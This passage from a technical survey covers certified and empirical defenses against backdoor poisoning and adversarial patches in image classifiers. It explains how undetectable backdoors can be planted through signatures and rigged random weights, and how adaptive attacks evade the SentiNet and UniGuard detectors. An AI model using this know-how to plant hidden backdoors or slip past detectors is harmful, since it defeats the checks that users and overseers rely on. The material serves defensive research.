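The noise also creates a practical problem, because networks trained only on noisy pictures do badly on clean ones. Adding new random noise to each test picture would weaken the bound, so Weber and colleagues give each network its own fixed noise pattern and add it to every test picture. They generate the pattern from a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that contains the network's weights. Since the trained network fully determines the pattern, it counts as part of the classifier in the proof. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small trigger norms from about 20% to about 80%.

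### How faint the trigger has to be

The main experiments used triggers of norm 0.1, which altered one pixel, altered four pixels, or blended a noise pattern into the whole picture. The table gives percentages, shown as a range where results differed among the three triggers. The last two columns cover only triggered pictures that had fooled an ordinarily trained network.

| | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Recovered accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
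|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 92.7–92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6–41.2 | 23.1–24.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5 | 56.7–56.8 | 42.8–42.9 | 24.1–24.5 |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8 | 91.5–91.8 | 29.9–38.6 | 9.2–15.9 |

These certified figures are hard to compare with PatchCleanser's because they cover only successful attacks, while PatchCleanser's count all test images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low because the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on just 50 images, 0.1% of the training set. RAB adds noise only to this fine-tuning data, so its certificate would not cover a backdoor already in the pretrained weights.

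A norm of 0.1 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change the three color values of a single pixel by about 0.058 each, or 15 of the usual 255 steps. A white 3 × 3 square on a mid-gray background has a norm of 2.6.

More agreement among the networks wouldn't close that gap. Even when all 1,000 vote for the same label, the adjustment for sampling error leaves p_A at about 0.993, so with σ = 0.2 the total change can be at most 0.49. Adding the white square to a single training picture already exceeds this limit. To certify even that one picture, σ would have to be above 1, which would make the typical noise larger than the difference between black and white. RAB, the first certificate designed for backdoors, therefore can't certify an ordinary patch trigger.

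### The same answer isn't always the right one

If RAB's certificate holds for a test picture, an ensemble of networks trained on the poisoned pictures gives it the same label as an ensemble trained on the same pictures without the trigger would.

In this comparison, the test picture carries the trigger both times. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign also works as an adversarial patch, so even networks trained on clean data output "speed limit". Both ensembles then give the same answer, and RAB can certify it. The certificate is correct, since the training data didn't cause the error, but it doesn't protect the driver from that error. RAB's certified accuracy excludes such cases because it counts only predictions that match the true label, but a user without the true label can't exclude them.

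The definition also leaves the attacker's false labels in the "clean" training set that RAB's formula uses. For the *BadNets* attack, that set would lack the yellow squares but still contain stop signs labeled as speed limits. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which change only labels remain possible.

### Keeping a poisoned picture away from most of the votes

Other certificates hold for a limited number of poisoned pictures, however much each one is changed. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into separate groups, trains one network on each, and takes a vote. A poisoned picture belongs to one group, so it can corrupt only one network, provided that changing it doesn't move other pictures between groups.

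If 70 of 100 networks vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit", 19 poisoned pictures can switch at most 19 votes, so "stop" still wins 51 to 49. This holds however the attacker alters those pictures and their labels, whether the added square is bright yellow or faint.

But even a unanimous vote of 100 networks tolerates only 49 poisoned pictures, which is 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% in their experiments. To tolerate that share of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 pictures, a defender would need more than 10,000 groups, with at most five pictures in each.

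Bagging replaces the fixed groups with random samples. If 50 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and each network is trained on 500 randomly drawn ones, about 61% of the networks are trained on no poisoned pictures. Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that the certificate of Jia and colleagues (2021) assumes the worst about the other networks. They consider this too pessimistic when the attacker can make only small changes.

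BagFlip draws random samples and adds a second kind of randomness by replacing some of the pixel values and labels in them with random ones. Its certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of values in a picture, by any amount. That suits a small patch much better than RAB's norm does, because a bright pixel counts no more than a faint one. However, Rose and Oprea point out that because BagFlip uses the same kind of noise for pixels and labels, it can certify against false labels only when there are as many possible pixel values as classes. With black and white pixels and ten classes, it has no certificate against the false labels in a *BadNets*-style attack.

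### Certifying the training data and the test picture together

Partition voting has the same gap as RAB, because its certificate covers only changes to the training data and assumes a fixed test picture. If the trigger also works as an adversarial patch, even networks trained without poisoned pictures may misclassify a test picture that contains it. A joint certificate must guarantee that the label stays the same when the attacker changes both the training data and the test picture.

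*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does this by adding test-time noise to partition voting. Suppose that 100 networks each classify many noisy copies of a stop sign, and 90% of all the answers are "stop". Ten poisoned pictures could corrupt ten networks that would otherwise always have been right. The other 90 networks would then answer "stop" 80/90, or 88.9%, of the time. A trigger with a norm of σ/2 on the test picture can lower that rate to 76.4%. "Stop" still gets at least 0.9 × 76.4%, or about 69%, of all the answers.

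The same paper certifies DP-SGD, a training method that caps each picture's influence on the network and adds noise to every training step. Its experiments with both methods used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and again the change to the test picture had to be small. In one set of MNIST experiments, the change had a norm of 0.2.

PECAN also combines a certificate for the training data with one for the test picture. In principle, PatchCleanser could supply the second certificate. Suppose 71 of 100 networks would pass its two-mask check on a picture if all the training data were clean. Ten poisoned training pictures can make at most ten of those networks fail the check. The remaining 61 still pass, so with PatchCleanser each gives the right label whatever patch the attacker adds, and they outvote the other 39. This guarantee follows from combining the two proofs. The drawbacks are that each network would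 learn from only a hundredth of the data and PatchCleanser would have to run 100 times per picture.

Rose and Oprea combine random sampling with noise, and let the defender set separate limits on the number of poisoned pictures, the change to each one, the change to its label, and the change to the test picture. With sampling, the same amount of noise protects against much more poisoning. Suppose 260 of 13,000 training pictures (2%) are poisoned with a trigger of norm 1, and the test picture carries the trigger too. An ensemble trained on the full set must withstand a total change of √261, or about 16. A random sample of 100 pictures contains two poisoned ones on average, which reduces the total to √3, or about 1.7.

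They certified over 45% of test pictures in their test on two MNIST digits, where the triggers had a norm of 1, the labels were correct and 2% of the training data was poisoned. RAB had no useful certificate when more than 0.5% was poisoned. On a black and white digit, switching a single pixel from black to white has a norm of 1, and adding a white 3 × 3 square to a black area has a norm of 3.

The method loses its advantage over plain bagging before it reaches that size. On MNIST, when the attacker poisoned only training pictures and left the test picture alone, the certificate for changes of norm 2 was almost the same as that of plain bagging, which allows changes of any size. The experiments required training 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

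The table compares the methods. In every row, the defender has to do the training.

| | What the defender does | What the certificate limits | Covers a change to the test picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | Trains on many noisy copies of the data | Total norm of the changes to training pictures | No |
| Partition voting | Trains one network per group | Number of poisoned pictures | No |
| Bagging | Trains on random samples | Number of poisoned pictures | No |
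| BagFlip | Trains on random samples with randomly replaced values | Number of poisoned pictures, and number of values changed in each | Yes |
| Rose and Oprea | Trains on random noisy samples | Number of poisoned pictures, and size of each change | Yes |
| PECAN | Joins a training-data certificate to a test-time one | Changes to both | Yes |

### What a downloaded model lacks

A person who downloads one finished network can't apply any of these methods, because they have no training run to repeat. Asking the supplier for a certified ensemble doesn't help either, because a malicious supplier could train 1,000 networks on the same poisoned pictures, without noise, and deliver them as a RAB ensemble. All 1,000 would label a stop sign with a Post-it "speed limit", and RAB's formula would give the largest possible safety margin. That margin is valid only if the supplier added the noise as prescribed.

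CBD is more directly relevant to this user. It inspects a trained model and is certified to detect a backdoor under stated conditions. An alarm gives the user reason to reject the model, but it doesn't recover the correct label for any picture. There are also backdoors that no practical detector can find.

### Planting a backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that undetectable backdoors can be planted in certain models. In their setting, a client such as a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time doesn't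 become impractically long as the classifier grows.

Their first construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and that changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. On a loan application, the signature could sit in the last digits of the requested amount.

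A random input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so a client who can only send queries will never see the two classifiers differ. This relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing other backdoored inputs doesn't help the client make a new one, whereas anyone who has seen a yellow Post-it used as a trigger can use another. But a client who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check.

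The second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)))

The training method picks the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, then learns only the weights wᵢ. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x.

A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector s and picks gᵢ so that each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer. For instance, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 and ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 2.5, adding s changes the cosine from 0.81 to −0.81.

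Each gᵢ still looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know s. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that distinguishing it from noise would require solving problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The trainer can use the client's data and follow the prescribed method exactly, tampering only with the random numbers.

This proof covers a small class of networks, not the deep image classifiers in the earlier experiments. There is a similar result for one other simple network. Anyone who has both an original input and its backdoored version can also easily recover the secret s by subtracting one from the other.

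A client might try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent has no effect. This protects the backdoor, but a client who fine-tuned the network would soon notice that nothing was changing. It remains an open question whether the backdoor hidden in the random numbers can also survive fine-tuning.

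### What this means for certifying robustness

A perfect training method would produce classifiers that no small change to the input can fool. If a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, the result is a second classifier that looks the same but can be fooled on every input.

Suppose an efficient program inspects classifiers and approves only those that no small change to the input can fool. It must reject the backdoored classifier, and since no efficient program can tell that classifier from the honest one, it must almost always reject the honest one too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore describe undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

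PatchCleanser doesn't contradict this, because it certifies its masking procedure's answers on particular pictures, not the network's own answers. But it wouldn't help much against the backdoor in the cosine network, because the changed values are scattered at random positions and one mask generally wouldn't hide them.

The obstacle also depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of the training examples. The attacker labels some examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the model learns the rule from them. But a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

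Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule improved together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result assumes that the defender has correctly labeled examples with and without the trigger, and getting these is often the hardest part in practice. It concerns working out the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect or remove the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who optimize the training inputs themselves or write directly to the weights.

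The strongest results on hidden backdoors require a malicious trainer, which is a risk for anyone who uses a downloaded model. The certificates in the table assume an honest trainer, so they don't protect these users.

### Averaging the backdoor away at test time

A client can verify the training itself if the supplier sends a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply, for example. Producing the proof takes the supplier much more computation than training alone, and the proof doesn't help a client who depends on the supplier to design the training method.

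Their other proposal works on a finished model. It replaces the model h, whose output is a number between −1 and 1, with its average h̃ over many noisy copies of the input. For any two inputs,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for any h, even a maliciously trained one. If σ is 10 and the trigger has a norm of 0.5, the output can change by at most 0.19, so an input that scored 0.6 without the trigger keeps its label.

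More noise also blurs the picture, but they proved that the average error grows by no more than 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in the input and L is the most that the true answer can change per unit of distance. This second bound is weak for photographs. Two pictures with values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart. If the true answer is −1 for some and 1 for others, L must be at least 2/√d, so the bound on the added error is at least 4σ. Since no error can exceed 2, the bound is informative only when σ is below 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the first bound can protect even a score of 1 only against triggers with a norm below about 0.13, close to the 0.1 in RAB's experiments.

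The actual accuracy loss may be much smaller than the bound. A user could choose a larger σ and measure accuracy on labeled pictures, since the first bound holds regardless. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can prepare a backdoor that responds to larger changes.

These bounds are consistent with the later objection by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues that a malicious trainer can defeat randomized smoothing on one chosen input. Averaging ensures that a small trigger barely changes the output, and the second bound is on the average error over all inputs, so neither guarantees a correct answer on the chosen input.

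### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem with the approach from their addition example. Each random input the model receives looks, on its own, like an ordinary one, so a model that is accurate on average will answer most of them well.

They define success by comparison with a clean model. The output must be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This is closer to RAB's guarantee than to PatchCleanser's, because it doesn't ensure the true label for any particular input.

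Their methods for linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time. Another method produces a whole clean model, and works when the true answer depends mainly on simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. All of these methods only need to query the model, so a backdoor that is invisible in the weights gives the attacker no advantage.

These problems are also fairly easy for a computer to learn from scratch. A removal method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model on trusted data, and the proofs achieve this by relying on a known structure in the true answers.

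## What has been tried as a single defense against both attacks?

Removing a backdoor from a model doesn't protect it from a patch that an attacker computes afterward. A defense that inspects every incoming image could in principle deal with both attacks, and researchers have built at least two detectors for this purpose. SentiNet looks for a region that makes the model give other images the same label when it is pasted onto them, and UniGuard looks for unusual activity inside the network. Both flag suspicious images but don't recover the correct label.

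### Pasting the suspect region onto other pictures

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) builds on the fact that many patches and patch triggers are made once and used on many images. They should therefore also change the labels a model gives to images the attacker has never seen.

SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find the suspect region, keeping everything above 15% of the map's maximum. This region often includes part of the real object, so SentiNet also classifies separate segments of the image, picks the two most confident labels other than the predicted one, and subtracts their Grad-CAM regions from the suspect region. The remaining region is more likely to contain only the patch or trigger.

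SentiNet then pastes the region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many the network gives the same label as the suspect image. A large harmless region could also change labels by covering the objects underneath, so as a control, SentiNet pastes noise of the same size and shape and records the network's average confidence.

Suppose the region is a Post-it that activates a backdoor. When pasted onto pictures of 100 other signs, it might make the network label 95 of them "speed limit", while a square of noise the same size leaves the network confident about most of them. A region is probably an attack if it changes many labels and the network stays confident when noise takes its place. SentiNet learns the normal range of both numbers from clean pictures, so it needs no examples of attacks.

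The table gives percentages and counts only attacks that had fooled the network.

| Network | Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered face recognizer | Trigger computed from the network's own neurons, then reinforced by fine-tuning | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| Tampered road-sign detector | Yellow flower planted through poisoned data | 85.0 | 13.1 |
| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Toaster patch | 98.5 | 4.8 |
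| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Two toaster patches | 99.2 | 4.8 |
| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7 | 9.8 |

SentiNet did worst on the flower, the only trigger designed independently of the network. The face trigger is closer to an adversarial patch, because the attacker computed it from the model before strengthening the model's response to it. Chou and colleagues attribute the flower result to the road-sign detector's coarser Grad-CAM maps, which is plausible, but one network isn't enough to check. SentiNet clearly works on large universal patches (the toaster covered about a quarter of each image), but there is weaker evidence that it works equally well on arbitrary triggers.

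Pasting seems to suit both attacks better than STRIP's blending, which stopped most adversarial patches from working. SentiNet pastes the suspect region into other pictures at full strength, which doesn't weaken a patch. But SentiNet can only detect a patch that works on those other pictures, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss one computed for a single image. LaVAN's squares are computed this way.

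### Following an image through the layers

In *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) present UniGuard as the first detector for both threats. They cite SentiNet only as a backdoor detector, although Chou and colleagues had also tested it on patches.

UniGuard relies on a simple argument about what a successful attack must do. In the network's early layers, an attacked picture of a dog may look much like the clean one. By the last layers it has to look like the target label, or the attack would fail. Nobody can say in advance at which layer the change happens, so UniGuard follows the image through all of them:

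1. It records the output of every convolutional layer and compresses each output to 400 numbers.
2. It treats the layers as successive moments in time and feeds their numbers to an LSTM, a network built for sequences, which compresses the whole series to 60 numbers.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the series into frequencies.
4. A detector trained only on clean images draws a tight boundary around their results and flags any image outside it. The defender chooses the rate of false alarms beforehand.

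The second step contributes most to detection. Removing it cut the share of triggers UniGuard caught in one test from 99.0% to 1.8%.

The main experiments used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. Fu and colleagues planted five backdoors, with triggers that included a white square in the corner, a faintly blended picture and a slight warping of the whole image. UniGuard detected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the images with triggers, and the actual false alarm rate was about 0.6% to 1.0%. Fu and colleagues also ran seven adversarial attacks on each backdoored network and on a clean one. UniGuard detected at least 96.0% of the successful attacks on the backdoored networks and at least 96.4% on the clean one. Results on sound recordings and text were similar.

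None of the seven attacks was an adversarial patch. All of them limit the change to the image so that people won't notice it. JSMA limits how many pixels change but doesn't confine them to one region. UniGuard did detect the white square, which is also a small local change, so it may well detect patches. But its "unified" detection covers backdoor triggers and faint adversarial noise, and it was not tested on the stop-sign stickers or the toaster.

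### Why share a defense?

A defender can't tell from a photo of a stop sign with a sticker on it whether the sticker is an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger. Fu and colleagues point out that even separate alarm settings for the two attacks would be useless, since the defender doesn't know which one to use.

Relying on a detector built for only one of the attacks is also risky. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the backdoor detector TED caught 51.5% of images from a simple adversarial attack, and NIC, built for adversarial examples, caught 38% of the white-square triggers. Februus and STRIP had failed similarly on patches.

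A model with a backdoor is still vulnerable to ordinary adversarial attacks. On Fu and colleagues' backdoored networks, these attacks succeeded on between 72% and 96% of images, so an attacker whose trigger stops working can use adversarial content instead.

Some attackers use both methods at once. Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, an attack that produces the wrong label only if the model has been poisoned and the image has a computed change. They report that it can get past defenses that treat the two threats separately.

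### Why keep them apart?

A backdoor is a fault in one model, so a defender may be able to repair the model once and then run it at normal speed. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested a repair that uses Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger. They added the reconstructed trigger to pictures of every class and fine-tuned the network until the trigger no longer predicted any class. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of a small sticker from 100% to 0.1%. A complex watermark was harder to reconstruct, and its success rate fell only from 99.7% to 39.3%.

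Repairing a model can remove a backdoor, but no similar repair works against adversarial patches, because an attacker can compute a new patch for the repaired model. A defender therefore has to check every image for patches, whether or not the model ever had a backdoor. Even after a repair, a user can't be certain that no other backdoor remains.

Many backdoor triggers also aren't patches. Some warp the whole picture, so SentiNet would have no small region to cut out. UniGuard can detect warps, but it needs access to the network's internal layers.

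The most serious objection to a shared detector seems to be that a malicious trainer controls the signals it relies on. Chou and colleagues tested attacks on Grad-CAM with an untampered network. When they optimized patches to fool the network while staying outside the area Grad-CAM highlighted, only about 10% did both. A patch in one corner also couldn't move the bright spot to another corner. These are good results against patches, but they provide little evidence about backdoors, because Noppel and colleagues trained networks to produce whatever Grad-CAM map they wanted.

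Chou and colleagues mention one trick that only an attacker who trains the network can use, which is to teach it to respond to SentiNet's noise pattern. They counter this by choosing the pattern after training and checking how the network reacts to it.

Fu and colleagues tested UniGuard against adaptive attacks by both a test-time attacker and a malicious trainer. Each attacker forced UniGuard's 60-number summary of the attacked image to stay close to that of the clean image. For JSMA, a test-time attack, this constraint lowered the share of images that fooled the model from 85% to 16%, and UniGuard still detected up to 87% of those. For the malicious trainer, it lowered clean accuracy by about 1 percentage point and barely reduced attack success, while UniGuard detected 89% of the triggered images. Roughly one in ten triggered images would therefore get through, compared with about one in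 fifty images from the test-time attack.

The comparison isn't exact, because the test-time attacker had a distance limit about 18 times tighter. But it fits the results on saliency maps, which a malicious trainer could also control more easily than a patch attacker could.

### Does protection against one attack invite the other?

Weng and colleagues found that two separate defenses can interfere with each other. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training pictures, all already in the target class, so every label remained correct. They then trained one network normally and another with adversarial training against faint changes. The table shows how often the sticker later produced the target label, in percent.

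| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.2 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial | 67.2 | 99.9 | 65.4 |

The proposed explanation is that an ordinary network can recognize a bird partly from faint textures that people don't notice, but adversarial training makes those textures unreliable. The network then relies more on large, stable features, such as a sticker that appears only on birds.

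This supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested in its published meta-review presenting the result as a finding about triggers added to correctly labeled pictures. Triggers added to falsely labeled pictures, as in *BadNets*, already succeed nearly every time on ordinary networks, so adversarial training can't raise their success rate much.

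Weng and colleagues also found a benefit from adversarial training. After the Neural Cleanse repair, the complex watermark succeeded only 1.2% of the time on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 39.3% on an ordinary one. However, the adversarially trained network had learned from correctly labeled poisoned images and the ordinary one from mislabeled ones, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

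Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, called the description of this trade-off incomplete because the trade-off depends on the type and size of the changes used in training. When training on CIFAR-10 changed each pixel value by up to 12/255, a checkerboard trigger succeeded 100% of the time. At 16/255, its success rate fell almost to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%.

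Moving pixels slightly worked much better than recoloring them. It cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suspect that the distortion breaks up the trigger's pattern during training. Moving pixels didn't work well against a picture blended into the whole image, where small changes in pixel values worked better. Training on both kinds of change lowered the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* likewise concludes that common kinds of adversarial training help only against certain triggers.

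Later work hasn't established this as a general rule. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theory paper, cites five studies and concludes that models hardened against some adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". One of the five is *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which Fu and colleagues group with methods that use one attack as a remedy for the other. Weng and colleagues mention one such remedy, in which the defender deliberately plants a backdoor as bait. Searches for adversarial content then tend to find the planted weakness, and the defender can recognize the result.

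Nearly all of this evidence concerns faint changes to the whole image, so it applies to patch defenses only indirectly. The clearest link is ASD, Zhang and colleagues' wavelet filter, which worked well against patches only when they combined it with adversarial training. If someone had poisoned the detector's training data with correctly labeled pictures, adversarial training might have made a backdoor easier to plant. PatchCleanser doesn't require adversarial training, and these experiments don't show whether training on masked images has a similar effect.

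The attacks can also strengthen each other directly. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, let the attacker adjust the image and the model together. In the notation used for the two attacks earlier, the attacker would

choose x′ and F to minimize L(F(x′), t) + λ · d(x′, x) + ν · s(F)

where d measures how much the image changes and s measures how much the model's answers change on images that aren't under attack. A large λ forces the attacker to rely on the model, and a large ν forces reliance on the image. Pang and colleagues alternate between improving x′ with the model fixed and improving F with the image fixed.

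Researchers report that combining a little of each attack achieves far more than the two would separately, and that attackers can use this to make backdoor triggers smaller, more transparent and harder to detect. Such a trigger is partly planted in the model and partly adversarial. Repairing the model might remove the planted part but leave a pattern that still has some effect, which is a reason to keep checking images after a repair.

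### What would two defenses cost?

The published figures come from different networks and machines, so they allow only a rough comparison. The table gives the number of calls to the protected classifier for a clean image. The figures for PatchCleanser and BDMAE come from Sun and colleagues' tests on backdoored networks. Neural attention distillation repairs a model once by retraining it with a small set of clean data. Its figures are averages over the seven attacks in Gao and colleagues' tests.

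| Defense | Predictions per clean image | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 36 if they all agree | 3.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.4 on 100 ImageNet classes |
| BDMAE | Nearly 50 | 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 12.8 on 100 ImageNet classes |
| Neural attention distillation | 1 | 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 |
| SentiNet | At least 200 | Flags 4.8% of ImageNet pictures |
| UniGuard | 1, plus the work of compressing every layer's output | Flags about 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures |

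SentiNet classifies many pictures for each image it checks because it pastes each suspect region and its noise control onto 100 pictures. It can test three regions, and it also classifies the image's segments. The network processes the pasted pictures as a batch, so they take only about 0.1 seconds. Dividing the image into segments takes most of SentiNet's total of 2.5 seconds. Chou and colleagues consider that total acceptable for face recognition but too slow for driving.

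UniGuard looks much faster because it compresses the early layers' output while the later layers run, but it may still be slow to give an answer. When Fu and colleagues built the detector, compressing the layers' output for 3,000 images took 35 minutes, or 0.7 seconds per image, although a new image may take less time once the detector is ready.

Running BDMAE and then PatchCleanser would take about 86 predictions per clean image. If their accuracy losses added up, the pair would lose 4 points on CIFAR-10 and about 16 on the 100 ImageNet classes, and the ImageNet loss would be too large for most uses.

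The order also affects PatchCleanser's proof, which assumes that the image outside the patch is unaltered. BDMAE chooses what to repaint by examining the attacked image, so a patch in one corner could cause it to repaint a different corner. To keep the proof, a defender would have to treat BDMAE and the network together as the classifier, fix BDMAE's random choices, and run both on every masked copy of the image. That would take nearly 1,800 predictions for a clean image.

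Repairing the model first avoids this problem, because PatchCleanser can then run unchanged on the repaired network. If the separate losses added up, the combined loss on CIFAR-10 would be nearly 10 points, and the backdoors still succeeded 7.8% of the time on average after the repair. PatchCleanser would provide a second defense against the patch triggers among them, but not against triggers spread over the whole image.
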